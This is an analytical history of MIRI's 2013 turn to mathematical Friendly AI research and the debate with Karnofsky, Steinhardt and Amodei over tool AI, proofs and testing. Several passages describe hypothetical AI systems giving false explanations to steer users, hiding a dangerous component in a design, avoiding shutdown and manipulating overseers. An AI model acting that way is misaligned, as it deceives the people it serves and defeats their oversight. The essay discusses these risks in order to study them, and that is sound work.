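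He suspected that Dai was really worried about lock-in, the danger that MIRI would carry on with its programme after the evidence had turned against it. Dai said his greater fear was the crowd of outside researchers that MIRI might set in motion. Muehlhauser left that point unanswered in the thread and proposed that the two of them talk it over with Yudkowsky in person. Dai agreed, though he warned that Yudkowsky was much better than he was at arguing in real time. (Lock-in did come up again. When MIRI turned to policy and outreach, a reader of its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* wondered whether staff it had recruited for technical ability could make the switch.)

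### How much strategy the mathematics taught

Dai asked what strategic information the technical work had produced. Muehlhauser answered, "Very little so far; we haven't been doing this for long."

He did say he hoped to learn what kinds of researcher the problem needed, how hard the mathematics and the philosophy were, which parts MIRI could hand to others, and which parts it should keep secret. If the problem proved less subtle than Yudkowsky expected, MIRI might even be able to get Google to do most of the work. Muehlhauser compared this to nanotechnology, where the obvious danger at first is "grey goo", tiny machines that copy themselves until they have consumed everything. People who work through the physics find that grey goo is probably easier to avoid than some of the other dangers, which changes what they should prepare for.

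The comparison works well for research on real designs but less well for toy problems, since a theorem about an agent with unlimited computing power may be little help in estimating how many engineers a real project would need. Dai thought that MIRI was using a lot of resources and risking considerable harm to get this information. Muehlhauser's admission means that the strategic benefit was still a hope, but it doesn't settle the matter, because the programme was only a few months old.

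### Knowledge in a few people's heads

Dai also complained that too much strategic thinking was unpublished. Muehlhauser had told him that Yudkowsky, Shulman, Bostrom and perhaps others seemed to have already considered most of the points in Dai's strategy posts, and that there was a lot more nobody had written down. MIRI's strategy meetings quickly reached arguments that insiders had known for five years or more. Dai asked whether he was alone in finding this crazy, since it meant that humanity might go through the arrival of superhuman AI with only two or three people having thought hard about how to make it go well, and that nobody outside could check their reasoning.

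Muehlhauser said that Dai was "preaching to the choir", because Muehlhauser had been trying to get this material written up since he arrived in April 2011. He said that paying Yudkowsky and Shulman more would not make them write faster, and that paying other people to interview them and write up notes had mostly failed. It worked when Muehlhauser did it himself, but he was busy running the institute. Yudkowsky and Shulman also had other valuable things to do. When Muehlhauser asked people who had recently become useful to MIRI how they had found it, the most common answer was *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel-length fan fiction that Yudkowsky was writing online.

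Dai took these failures as a reason to encourage everyone else. He argued that newcomers only had to catch up with what was public, not with what Yudkowsky and Shulman privately knew, so MIRI was wrong to tell them how far behind they were. He proposed strategy workshops and more discussion on Less Wrong, where one of Muehlhauser's posts had attracted 11 comments, compared with none for the same piece on MIRI's blog. A third participant thought that rediscovering even a small part of what the insiders knew would help, because more people could then check it.

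Dai also pointed out that it was inconsistent for the April announcement to say that more expository work might not be worth much when so much analysis was unwritten. Muehlhauser explained that he had meant basic introductions, which many people could write cheaply, and changed the text to specify work "of the kind we can easily purchase".

MIRI's review of its strategic work in 2013 largely supported Dai on this part of the argument. MIRI concluded that writing up what insiders already knew tended to be worth more per unit of effort than new strategic research, and that MIRI and FHI had "an uncommonly large backlog" of such material. A short post had taken 5 to 25 hours and an in-depth one 10 to 60. The two months spent on the tiling agents paper would have been enough for at least five in-depth posts, though the same people might not have been able to write them.

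Muehlhauser still thought new strategic insights were hard to produce. In the same review he wrote that it might take ten PhD theses to get a "2:1 Bayesian update" on one important question, such as when human-level AI will arrive. An update of that size would move someone from 50 percent confidence to 67 percent. But this is also a reason not to expect much strategic information from a handful of mathematics workshops.

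MIRI continued to work on strategy in 2013, though its April announcement may have suggested otherwise. Its output that year included 9 in-depth analysis posts, 14 short ones, 16 interviews with experts, and a dozen papers and book chapters, some of which its staff had written earlier. It held no strategy workshops, although Dai had asked for them.

### Gowers and Baez

Dai also objected that the greater ease of interesting academics in mathematics was no reason to prefer it unless their attention did as much good there as it would elsewhere. MIRI thought it already had academics' attention. It posted the draft on probabilistic logic on 22 March 2013, and within hours Timothy Gowers and several other professional mathematicians had commented on it. Gowers, of Cambridge, holds a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. MIRI cited this response as evidence in the April announcement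 and told its newsletter readers that it was exciting to see how much faster mathematics attracted interest than philosophy or forecasting.

Both texts linked to Gowers's comment without saying what he thought of the draft. His comment within hours shows that a famous mathematician noticed the work, which was more attention than most of MIRI's papers had received, but it doesn't show that he meant to work on the problem. MIRI's long review of that year's Friendly AI research does not mention him.

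John Baez, a mathematical physicist at the University of California, Riverside, wrote about the draft on Google+, where 26 people shared his post, and then wrote a longer article on his blog. The attention impressed some Less Wrong readers in the thread under *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*. One said that the interest from Baez and Gowers had considerably raised their confidence that MIRI could produce solid mathematics and thereby attract better mathematicians, but still rated MIRI's chance of succeeding in its mission as "pretty low". Another had never expected the institute to produce anything scientifically notable. A third found the result interesting as mathematics but couldn't see what it had to do with AI safety.

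Gowers had the same difficulty. When Baez later posted about Löb's theorem while attending a MIRI workshop, Gowers asked for even a small clue to its connection with AI. Yuan, who had been to an earlier workshop, replied with the standard example of an AI that wants to trust its successors' proofs. He added that such an AI would already have to do the reasoning it wanted its successors to do, and asked why it would then build them.

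A Less Wrong reader thought this last part was wrong, because being able to prove something is different from knowing what is worth proving. A chess player can verify a forced mate that someone else points out, even if they couldn't have found it themselves. The reply conceded that the toy model ignores the search for useful things to prove.

Gowers's question partly supports MIRI's case, because he was evidently willing to look at the mathematics before anyone had convinced him that it mattered for AI. But it also shows that after months of publicity, one of the most prominent people to notice the work still didn't know what it was for.

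MIRI reported that in October 2013 Yudkowsky spoke at MIT and Christiano spoke in the Logic at Harvard series. Aaronson (2013), in *Three things that I should’ve gotten around to years ago*, pointed readers of his computer science blog to both talks, and one reader tracked down the drafts behind them. Serious logicians and computer scientists could now easily find MIRI's work, but the workshops were a better test of whether they would join in.

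### Who came to the workshops

MIRI held five in 2013:

| Month | Length | Participants | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 3 weeks | 12 | As many open problems as possible |
| July | 1 week | 8 | Self-reflective agents and limits on reasoning |
| September | 1 week | 11 | Decision theory |
| November | 1 week | 11 | As in July |
| December | 1 week | 13 | As in July |

Only five people stayed for the whole April workshop, but it made more progress per day than the July workshop. The November workshop took place at FHI in Oxford and the others in Berkeley.

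Thirty-five different researchers filled the 55 places in the table. Fifteen had PhDs, nine of them in mathematics and four in computer science. Three held university posts at assistant professor level or above. Seven more visitors came for a first day only, including the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb and the mathematician Nik Weaver. Nearly all the participants were under 30 and had published little. The advance list for April in MIRI (2013) included Steinhardt, who soon became one of the programme's main critics.

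The problems drew mainly graduate students, post-docs and independent researchers, which is weak support for the claim that any mathematician with the right background could get interested. Muehlhauser wanted more experienced people, who would know related results, productive research tactics and how to get a paper through peer review.

Between June and December, MIRI received 227 serious applications for future workshops, not counting those it had discarded from people who, for example, wanted to come to America to learn algebra. It judged 60 of the applicants promising and still had 47 applications to process. Of the 60, 23 attended a workshop that year, and MIRI had had little or no earlier contact with about half of those 23. Bringing in about a dozen promising newcomers through the application page in roughly seven months was a decent result for an unknown institute with a strange research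 programme, but it was far from creating a new academic field.

The workshops worked better for recruiting staff. MIRI expected to hire two of the participants in the first half of 2014. When MIRI asked first-time guests how glad they were to have come, the median score was 8.5 out of 10.

They also produced mathematics. Muehlhauser's impression was that MIRI had made about as much public progress on Friendly AI in 2013 as in all its earlier years combined, though that was a low baseline. The December workshop alone produced seven technical reports. *Results from MIRI's December workshop* explains that these were written up quickly because results from earlier workshops had taken a long time to appear even as drafts. The post refers readers to Baez's blog for an introduction.

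The workshops had not led to as much independent work as Muehlhauser had hoped. Participants proved results during the week they spent together, but too few continued the work at home. Even so, according to MIRI, he wrote in 2014 that events since April 2013 had made him more confident in the direction.

### What researchers complained about

Muehlhauser thought part of the problem was the writing. When he talked to the top researchers MIRI wanted, perhaps their most common complaint was that its work wasn't formal enough, or that they couldn't understand it without more effort than they cared to make. He cited as an example his conversation with Steinhardt on 21 January 2014, which MIRI (2014) published in edited form.

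Steinhardt complained that much of Yudkowsky's writing was neither clear nor concise. Muehlhauser had raised this with Yudkowsky and was surprised to find that they meant different things by clarity. Muehlhauser's posts might leave readers with a well-organised map of the concepts, whereas Yudkowsky thought writing was clear if it made readers feel the conclusion "in their bones". Steinhardt called this evangelising. He said it had brought many people to Less Wrong, but the sceptical researchers MIRI now wanted didn't necessarily want to read something exciting that pushed a particular view.

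Muehlhauser blamed "inferential distance", the amount of background that a listener lacks. He would meet an AI researcher who said that human-level AI was 300 years away but had never looked into the question. When Muehlhauser asked what the trend looked like if one measured progress per hour of good research instead of per year, the researcher would admit to never having thought about it. Others insisted that nobody could put a probability on such things. He would reply that by saving for retirement, they were already betting that AI would not overturn the economy in the next 15 years.

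Steinhardt had some sympathy with the researchers. He said that even the best forecasters had done badly over long periods, and that the date of human-level AI had little effect on an academic's daily work. Whether it was 20 years away or 100, researchers should work on the same next fundamental problem. Muehlhauser disagreed, arguing that someone who expected AI in more than 150 years should perhaps work on preventing engineered plagues instead of AI safety. Steinhardt granted that dates should affect which field or subfield people choose, but not which problem they work on within it.

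Steinhardt told Muehlhauser that he didn't know how to convince AI researchers that decision theory was relevant to safety, "because I don't think it's likely to be relevant". This was his most damaging remark, and clearer writing wouldn't have answered it. He understood the proposal well enough to reject it, so Muehlhauser's diagnosis of unfamiliarity didn't apply to him.

MIRI's transcript also records Steinhardt's alternative, which was to start with today's systems, move gradually to more complex ones, and show researchers the "next core difficulty" at each stage. He said specialists in program analysis were already fairly good at proving that a program meets a formal requirement, but were stuck on how to write one that matches what people intuitively want. They would be delighted by progress on this, but few of them worked on it because it was known to be very hard and they saw no good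 approach. He thought a measure of progress would help, since people tend to work on what they can evaluate.

Muehlhauser was open to much of this. He thought that program synthesis, in which software writes programs to meet a specification, might be more likely to help than MIRI's decision theory. An AI might have a small decision-making core, proven to work as specified, surrounded by unproven software for vision and movement. Engineers had already proved the correctness of seL4, a small operating system core, and run ordinary drivers on top of it. But Muehlhauser doubted that solving easier problems would always lead to a solution to the harder one, because nobody could simply test a self-improving AI, switch it off, adjust it and test it again.

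He also saw that such a framing might not attract people to the work Yudkowsky thought useful. That bothered Muehlhauser less, since he thought a wider range of work might matter.

### Whether the mathematicians have to care

In its review of 2013, MIRI wrote that a broad community can do much Friendly AI research without calling it that or even caring about it. MIRI also drew a lesson in tension with this one, that researchers make more progress when they have Friendly AI in mind.

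As evidence for the first lesson, Muehlhauser said he had found earlier academic work related to every open problem Yudkowsky had described. Roboticists had studied "adjustable autonomy", in which a machine gets more or less freedom to act without a person's approval. Jürgen Schmidhuber had been writing about self-improving programs since 2003, and economists had written extensively about combining different people's values by voting. Muehlhauser concluded that MIRI's research didn't have to look "alien" to academics.

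He also thought none of this work had solved MIRI's problems, which fits the second lesson at least as well. Researchers had come close to the problems while pursuing their own aims, and had then continued to pursue those aims.

The probabilistic logic shows how this can happen. A mathematician who liked the result might well try it on set theory. Bertrand Russell's famous paradox concerns the set $R$ of all sets that are not members of themselves. If $R$ is a member of itself, it isn't, and if it isn't, it is. With probabilities in place of truth, one can ask only that

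$$P(R \in R) = P(R \notin R) = 1 - P(R \in R),$$

so $P(R \in R) = \tfrac12$ and the contradiction disappears. Christiano and his colleagues were hoping to build a whole set theory this way, and MIRI announced a second paper on it. It is an attractive idea, and a logician could happily spend years on it. Someone worried about self-modifying AI would want a version that a computer can run and an example of an agent using it, which is probably duller work and harder to publish.

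MIRI's evidence for the second lesson has a weakness, though, because the review mostly relied on Yudkowsky's view of what counts as Friendly AI research. People who shared his concerns were likely to do more of the work he considered relevant, whether or not he was right about what an AI would need. Nearly everyone who had worked on these problems for long already cared about Friendly AI, so MIRI had few mathematicians without that concern to compare them with.

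The lessons are compatible if people who specialise in Friendly AI pick the problems and decide what to ask next, while anyone can supply a proof or find a mistake. Muehlhauser similarly wrote that finding and formulating the problems especially benefits from years of specialising in Friendly AI. The reader who noticed that the draft's main theorem was trivial as stated needed no opinion about AI to do so.

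But this arrangement still needs a fair number of specialists who accept MIRI's reasons for worrying, and those reasons include many of the disputed assumptions that made it hard to interest academics in strategic research. Mathematics could get researchers to listen to MIRI at first without those assumptions, as it did with Gowers, but apparently could not get them to do the sustained work MIRI wanted. Muehlhauser told Steinhardt that even with better communication and a more familiar framing, he was "still left with the problem of getting people to care about FAI".

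## The opposing case from Karnofsky, Steinhardt and Amodei

Karnofsky, Steinhardt and Amodei all belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and work to where they do the most good. They were already worried enough about AI to spend much of a day in October 2013 arguing about it with MIRI, but they thought MIRI had the wrong programme. Karnofsky wanted to wait until there was better AI to study the problem with. Steinhardt and Amodei doubted that developers had to build in safety from the start, and they thought MIRI was trying to win over the wrong academics.

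### Tools and agents

Karnofsky had published his objections, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), in May 2012, when MIRI was still the Singularity Institute. He asked readers to imagine that the institute had built what it believed was a Friendly AI, that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked its formal argument that the AI's goals were good, and that somebody then switched the AI on.

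He put the chance of disaster at over 90 percent. The formal definition of "safe" might not match what the programmers meant, or it might match and still be catastrophic in a way nobody had foreseen. The AI's picture of the world might contain a flaw that showed up only after the AI had changed a great deal. He admitted that he had no tight argument for the number. He based it on a feeling that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them, and this plan amounted to "the world's largest bet on a highly complex theory".

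His alternative was what he called tool AI, and his model for it was Google Maps. The program scores possible routes and displays the best one, and a user who dislikes it changes the settings. Suppose a program has data $D$ and a quantity $P$ that somebody wants more of. It works out

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}[P \mid a, D],$$

the action with the highest expected score. An agent then carries out $a^*$. A tool displays $a^*$, along with the results it predicts and some alternatives, and stops there. Karnofsky argued that wherever programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can leave out the action, and that practically all existing software can run this way. He saw no reason to expect a tool to deceive its user, since nothing in the program directs it to increase $P$.

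He thought a general AI in this mode could help people design a safe agent and test its goals before anyone let it act. It might help so much that all earlier theory about Friendliness became "moot". Some people objected that somebody would build an agent anyway, to beat their rivals. He replied that a programmer that reckless would not slow down to apply MIRI's theory either. This is a good answer about reckless programmers, but it doesn't cover a careful one who makes a mistake.

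Yudkowsky replied on Less Wrong soon afterwards. He accepted that a tool might turn out to be the best design, but argued that Friendly AI specialists would still be needed, because somebody would have to write the part that explains the plan. The full explanation for one of Deep Blue's pawn moves is a tree of billions of positions. If a tool outputs a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody can check unaided that the protein will fold as predicted.

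Scoring the explanations too, which is the obvious fix, brings back the old difficulty. Suppose the program gets credit for predictions that the user understands and that come true. One of Yudkowsky's readers imagined a patient who asks such a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program tells him he will certainly die soon, he kills himself in despair, and the disease is gone at no cost. If the program instead gets credit for outcomes the user would like, it may score best by giving a false explanation that leads the user to such an outcome. Yudkowsky claimed only that "just make suggestions" was English and not yet a design, and did not claim that any of these failures was certain.

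He also thought Karnofsky had a skewed sample of software, because people mostly notice the programs that talk to them, while cars adjust their fuel mix and trading programs place orders in microseconds without asking anyone. He questioned the 90 percent figure by asking what Karnofsky already knew that 100 experts would miss. The question is fair because the figure has so little support, although someone can have good reason to expect errors in a complicated plan without being able to name them.

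In the comments, Karnofsky applied his idea to AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent. Yudkowsky objected that AIXI's hypotheses are arbitrary programs that predict incoming data, so nobody would know which part of a program stood for a road or a patient, and there would be nothing intelligible to display. Karnofsky answered that Google Maps doesn't think as he does either, and that programmers had got round this many times. Yudkowsky then cited the winning entry in Netflix's million-dollar contest to predict film ratings, which blended 107 algorithms and would be much harder to explain. Karnofsky guessed that its builders had good displays for seeing why it recommended what it did, which they could have confirmed or denied, and said he might look into it.

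### The better laboratory

Karnofsky had doubts about timing before he wrote his essay. GiveWell (2011) published his conversation with Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped create Skype and supported the institute. Tallinn wanted research on "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if it began to behave unexpectedly. He conceded that such tools were hard to value because nobody knew when anyone would need them. Karnofsky said that was exactly his issue. He compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the Internet, or even before the computer.

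By October 2013 Karnofsky was describing this as a choice of laboratory. According to Open Philanthropy's transcript, he thought the right laboratory was one "where you're able to poke your AI", rather than pure theory. When Yudkowsky said he probably expected Friendly AI to be harder than Karnofsky did, Karnofsky replied that he had always assumed the reverse. He thought the odds of solving the problem without a tool were basically zero, and that it might remain almost impossible even with one.

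Karnofsky expected tool AI to make the work easier "by orders of magnitude". If it makes research 100 times faster, ten years of theory done beforehand saves about five weeks later and hardly seems worth funding. But this assumes that people will have the tool well before anyone builds something dangerous, which Yudkowsky doubted. If they have it for only two weeks, they can do about four years' worth of work with it, and the ten years of earlier work will be most of the theory they ever have.

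Yudkowsky also doubted that the safest kind of tool would arrive in time. Steinhardt described a system that translates an English question into a formal query, looks up the answer in a large database and does nothing else. Amodei found this quite plausible. Yudkowsky thought a system with no goals at all might be possible, but would take 50 years longer to build than a Friendly AI. He expected people and AIs to build advanced AI together, and he didn't see how a system without goals could help with its own design. Steinhardt and Amodei pointed out that compilers and proof assistants, which have no goals, already helped programmers.

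Yudkowsky thought the more useful kind of tool, which makes plans, could go wrong even without lying. In his example, someone asks it for a machine that makes a protein to cure malaria, and its design might include a small AI that does the job faster. The tool labels this part the "malaria curing efficiency modulator". The explanation is hard to follow, but somebody builds the machine anyway because people are dying of malaria.

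Amodei thought people would catch this because the tool's forecasts of the world with and without that component must diverge at some point, and anyone who looked at them would see the difference. Yudkowsky replied that this would work unless somebody had stopped the tool from forecasting more than a year ahead, as another safety measure. Steinhardt found the reply strange, and it does depend on people choosing a precaution that defeats another one. Yudkowsky's broader point was that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to gather resources, avoid being switched off and manipulate people. He compared blocking these behaviors one at a time to playing whack-a-mole.

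Amodei also suggested limiting how many rounds of advice and feedback an AI gets before people redesign it, or minimizing what it remembers between rounds. Google Maps can work this way, recalculating a route from scratch after every mile. Yudkowsky said that designing a Boeing 747 is different, because the wing and the rest of the plane have to fit each other. If an AI can design a wing, have its memory wiped and still design a matching plane, he argued, then whatever made it manipulate people the first time will work just as well the second time. Amodei had claimed only that some such measures would reduce the risk, and Yudkowsky's example doesn't rule that out.

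Karnofsky complained that the discussion assumed a moment when somebody hands an AI its goals and says "go". Yudkowsky pictured a "big green Run button", but only at the end of a long period of human checking, once a calculation showed that more supervision would do more harm than good. Both wanted human oversight, but Yudkowsky thought nobody could tell how much protection it gave without the theory MIRI was working on.

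### How late safety can enter

Steinhardt saw designing for safety from the first day as one side of a trade-off, while MIRI saw it as a requirement. If developers start that early, researchers have less of a technical problem to solve, but somebody has to persuade the developers before they begin. More technical work would let developers add safety later, with less persuading. He called this a "sliding scale" and thought MIRI had settled at one end of it without enough reason.

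Yudkowsky had never had much hope of approaching a careless project in 30 years' time with results that would make its AI safe. He knew of no technique for turning a powerful system made of arbitrary parts into a Friendly AI. Muehlhauser compared the problem to autopilot software, where engineers choose a design partly because they can make guarantees about it. He thought the quickest route to AGI was probably a "massive kluge" of machine learning and narrower programs, which nobody would choose for the guarantees they could make about it.

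Amodei asked how far the need for care extended to the components of a Friendly AI. He imagined that in 10 or 20 years Google builds a visual system about as good as a person's, and people use it to fly planes and steer robots, though nobody can say exactly how it recognises things. He asked whether a Friendly AI containing this module would already be unsafe.

Yudkowsky was "basically happy" to include an opaque module if programmers understood its learning method and it only formed beliefs and didn't choose actions. He became nervous about modules that set policy, above all policy on how the AI should rewrite itself. He would also worry about a mass of evolving programs that nobody understood, but he thought very few existing AI methods were like that. So he and Amodei were closer on perception than their opening exchanges suggested. Yudkowsky thought a Friendly design could include opaque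 parts, even parts from somebody else's AI, but that nobody could add Friendliness to a finished system. On Steinhardt's scale, enough research might make that possible, though neither he nor Yudkowsky had an example to offer.

Steinhardt also disputed that AI researchers generally regarded reflectivity as an important problem. He argued that self-modification makes less difference than it appears to. A fixed program that runs whatever code it finds in a certain block of memory, and lets that code edit the block, behaves just like a program that rewrites itself, though the outer program never changes. Yudkowsky answered that he cared about self-modifying agents with goals. Steinhardt's equivalence is correct, but the agent's goals are in the block, and something still has to keep them intact while the code around them changes.

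Steinhardt and Yudkowsky also disagreed about the subject Steinhardt preferred, how an AI could learn its goals. Existing programs, such as the one that learned from a driver, chose from a fixed family of goals. Steinhardt saw no great gap between this and learning goals of any kind, but Yudkowsky thought the gap was huge. For example, a program that can represent a driver's wishes only as weights on different road surfaces will never learn that she drives slowly because a baby is asleep in the back, however many trips it records. According to MIRI's published summary of the meeting, Yudkowsky said that the family would have to include every computable goal before anyone could hope that it contained "the right thing to do".

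### Would a badly built AI fail early?

Amodei was more hopeful about incompetent designs. He thought an AI trained in a virtual world might carry over unnoticed assumptions that would cause it to fail in the real one. Perhaps a large share of the AIs that could end the world would make a mistake like this first and never become dangerous.

Yudkowsky agreed that safety and competence go together, but said the connection runs one way, since an AI has to work in order to be safe but can work without being safe. He repeated his view that reality corrects an AI's beliefs but not its goals. If a cosmic ray makes an AI believe that things fall upwards, its predictions fail, and the AI can use its undamaged parts to detect the error. If the ray alters a tenth of its goals, the AI has nothing to check the altered goals against, even though the other nine tenths are intact.

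Steinhardt thought indirection might close this gap. If an AI's goal is to do what people want, then what people want is a fact about the world, and evidence can correct the AI's beliefs about it. Yudkowsky accepted that someone could write such a rule, but doubted that evidence would lead an AI to the right concepts. His example was Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged woman whose family fought in court over whether to remove her feeding tube. An AI could predict everything observable about her without deciding whether she was still a person, so no failed prediction would ever correct its answer. According to MIRI, the three critics disagreed and thought "person" was a natural category. Amodei said that a crack addict's brain activity is very different from that of someone living a fulfilled life. Yudkowsky granted that any two such brains differ, but thought prediction gave an AI no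 reason to sort all human lives into those two groups.

Yudkowsky, Steinhardt and Amodei misunderstood each other when discussing another of Yudkowsky's examples, in which an AI makes people happy because that is the only way it can make them smile. Once it is powerful enough, it covers everything in smiling faces and nobody is happy. Steinhardt called this an "extraordinarily dysfunctional AI", and Amodei thought its model of the world must be very brittle. Yudkowsky said the AI had understood the difference between happiness and a smiley face all along, but the programmers hadn't understood what it was pursuing.

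Steinhardt had a better objection. The world changes constantly, so a system that relied on surface features would break as soon as Google moved its home page to another address, long before it became superintelligent. Developers would have to make it robust just to get it working. But this argument applies only to features whose failure stops the system from working. Smiles and happiness still occur together after most ordinary changes, so an AI could keep working through thousands of such changes while pursuing smiles instead of happiness.

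### What a thousand successful trials prove

Steinhardt had the impression that Yudkowsky did not trust statistical guarantees at all. Yudkowsky said he trusted them to hold exactly as stated. If the trials really were like draws from a barrel, and 1,000 of them had gone well, he would give the next one less than a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing.

The classical rule for this case, due to Laplace, agrees with him. If every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, then after $n$ successes and no failures the chance that the next trial fails is

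$$\frac{1}{n+2},$$

or 1 in 1,002 here. A more cautious engineer would ask how high the failure rate $p$ could be while leaving at least a 5 percent chance of a run this good:

$$(1-p)^{1000} \ge 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \le 0.003.$$

Both calculations assume that the trials are independent and that the next one comes from the same barrel. Yudkowsky thought the second assumption would fail for a superintelligence because of what he called a change of context. Its makers would have tested it while it was still weaker than they were and before it had most of its abilities.

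Statisticians can allow for a limited amount of change. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that any event has under the old and the new conditions. Then

$$p_{\text{new}} \le p_{\text{old}} + \delta.$$

With $\delta$ at 1 percent, the engineer's 0.3 percent becomes 1.3 percent, which may be tolerable. If the AI spends all its time in situations that never came up in testing, $\delta$ is 1 and the trials provide no guarantee. The system may still behave well, but the engineer needs some other reason to expect that, such as knowledge of how it works.

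Steinhardt argued that statistical methods can be very robust without strong assumptions. He pointed to the brain, which keeps working when a part is removed because no small core makes all the decisions. Yudkowsky replied that people do badly in environments they didn't evolve in, such as one with high-fructose corn syrup. Steinhardt said they don't do that badly, which is true, though most people lack the power to reshape the world to suit their desires.

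In Amodei's summary, everyone agreed that general AI would be far harder to make safe than a Mars rover, but they disagreed about whether this called for more formal proof or more statistics. Steinhardt thought the rover was a poor model because its engineers could count on a very simple environment. Yudkowsky doubted that testing could get a superintelligence to even a 90 percent chance of working.

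### What Yudkowsky wanted to prove

He wanted proofs about how an AI forms and revises its beliefs, not about the outside world, and the beliefs themselves would stay uncertain. He compared this to chip design, where engineers can prove that a circuit multiplies correctly if its transistors work as specified, without proving anything about the numbers people will multiply. He was not sure how much anyone could prove even about the AI's reasoning. Exact Bayesian reasoning takes too much computing, so he hoped for a proof that rewriting the approximate version would not add a new, independent chance of error each time.

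Testing is badly suited to that job, even if the context never changes. Suppose an AI will rewrite itself 1,000 times and its makers want less than a 1 percent chance that any rewrite corrupts its goals. If the errors are independent, each rewrite must have less than about a 1 in 100,000 chance of corrupting them. By the cautious engineer's standard, showing this takes some 300,000 flawless trials per rewrite, or 300 million in all. In a 2005 message, Yudkowsky explained that a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as one of ten, provided the axioms are consistent.

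The message appears in MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013), which came out less than four weeks before the meeting and conceded much to the critics. Its main evidence came from cryptography. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that anyone who could efficiently break his encryption could also efficiently factor large numbers, which mathematicians believe is hard but have not proved. Ron Rivest soon noticed that an attacker could get around this protection by tricking a user into decrypting a message the attacker had chosen.

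Rabin's system encrypts a message by squaring it and keeping the remainder after dividing by a public number whose factors are secret. Suppose the public number is 77. The attacker picks 10, squares it and gets a remainder of 23. He then asks the user to decrypt 23. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave a remainder of 23, and the user may well answer 32. The difference between 32 and 10 is 22, which shares the factor 11 with 77, so the attacker now knows the secret factors. Rabin's proof was correct, but it did not cover an attacker who could ask the user to decrypt numbers.

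Proofs can also be wrong. MIRI cited a digital signature scheme from 2007 that its inventors had "proved" secure. Their four-page proof contained a mistake, which let other researchers break the scheme two years later. MIRI concluded that no AI could be "provably friendly" in the strongest sense, since the definition of friendliness might leave something out and the proof might contain an error. When Karnofsky explained his 90 percent figure, he had quoted Wei Dai making nearly the same argument, also based on cryptography.

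MIRI's message was that an AI with a proof behind it might work, and that "if we don’t prove it correct, it definitely won’t work". The evidence from cryptography supports the first claim, but MIRI mostly asserted the second. András Kornai had argued for something close to the second claim in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, a paper for a conference at Oxford. He took acceptable levels of risk from ordinary safety engineering and claimed that only mathematical proof could bring the risk from AGI down to those levels. His argument shows why one would want a proof, but an AI without one could still turn out well.

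MIRI did not expect to verify a whole AI either, only perhaps its top layer of control, and it called proof a useful complement to testing. At the meeting, Muehlhauser also described using both, plus spare hardware, and Steinhardt objected only to relying "entirely" on formal methods. The argument over proof and statistics was therefore mostly about how much people could learn from testing an AI that later became much more capable.

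### What each side expected AI to be

Yudkowsky and Steinhardt pictured the technology differently, as their exchange about whether neural networks had "lost" shows. Yudkowsky made an exception for a newer kind, the deep belief network, which Steinhardt said was a rebranded neural network.

Steinhardt thought that logical approaches were unlikely to scale to human-level AI and that the classical theory of rational choice was a bad framework for it. Amodei's examples were perceptual systems that learn from data. Both thought an AI that maximised an explicit utility function was one possibility among several, and probably not the most likely.

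Yudkowsky said that the first powerful AI could begin as a "big soup of heuristics" and later turn itself into an agent with something like beliefs and a utility function. Steinhardt and Amodei both disagreed. If he was right, MIRI's mathematics described what many different systems would eventually become, and it mattered less which kind came first. The mathematics would apply much less to a system that remained a mix of heuristics.

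Steinhardt was right about the field, which neural networks went on to dominate. This weakened Yudkowsky's claim that researchers now preferred systems they could understand. It also somewhat weakened Amodei's case, since he had used the same claim to argue that the remaining gap in transparency might not be very large.

### Whom to recruit

Karnofsky thought MIRI should spend more time with Steinhardt and the people he knew in AI, and less on "whatever academics we can get to pay attention to us". Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the problem. Muehlhauser had said he wanted the smartest people in the world working on it, but Steinhardt thought this was an oversimplification because people are good at different things. He also advised MIRI not to judge newcomers by their proposals for at least the first 100 hours. Judging them that way sooner, he said, would be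 as silly as judging Yudkowsky by how well he could implement a machine learning algorithm.

Muehlhauser was puzzled, since engaging academics was much of his daily work. Yudkowsky was less hopeful about AI researchers. He thought they might accept that a very intelligent machine could want nothing but paperclips, but not that human values are so fragile that an AI which got 90 percent of them right might produce a future worth almost nothing. Muehlhauser's example was a future with everything in it except consciousness. On a visit to MIT, Yudkowsky had described his work to a researcher and was soon defending the idea that an AI's goals should be stable at all. The conversation had turned to the idea that machines are our children and ought to go their own way.

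Amodei and Steinhardt thought MIRI could describe its problems in English and explain why they mattered, because academics know how to make a problem precise once they understand it. Yudkowsky said he treasured "such miracles" but didn't intend to rely on them. In January 2014 Steinhardt told Muehlhauser that missing background knowledge might not be MIRI's main difficulty with researchers. As MIRI paraphrased him, "cultural distance and communication distance" were perhaps bigger problems, and it wasn't obvious that more mathematics would bring MIRI closer to people who build learning systems in either respect.

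Karnofsky wanted a whole academic field, on the scale of string theory, to work on the problem because he thought it was too hard for Yudkowsky and a team Yudkowsky had trained. Yudkowsky said he would find this much more attractive if he could see how everyone might learn to build a Friendly AI without someone learning to build an unfriendly one five years earlier. He thought most of the work was the same for both. Karnofsky answered that people had sometimes agreed to hold back a dangerous technology until they were ready, often with governments taking control of it.

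### The points they really disagreed on

MIRI listed twelve disagreements after the meeting. Steinhardt wrote the first draft, and Yudkowsky rewrote his own side. Some of the disagreements depend on others. The list leaves out the many points the participants agreed on, including that the problem was extremely hard.

Amodei thought the "linchpin" was transparency, meaning how well people could see what a powerful AI was doing and why. He didn't find even Deep Blue very opaque, since people can inspect its search and summarise the move it ranks highest, the replies it predicts and its answers to them. Yudkowsky agreed "to some extent", and he thought easy transparency was the one thing that might make Friendly AI much easier than he expected. If people can read an AI's plans, most of Karnofsky's case for tools and laboratories is sound, and they will catch the smiling-faces AI before it does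 any harm.

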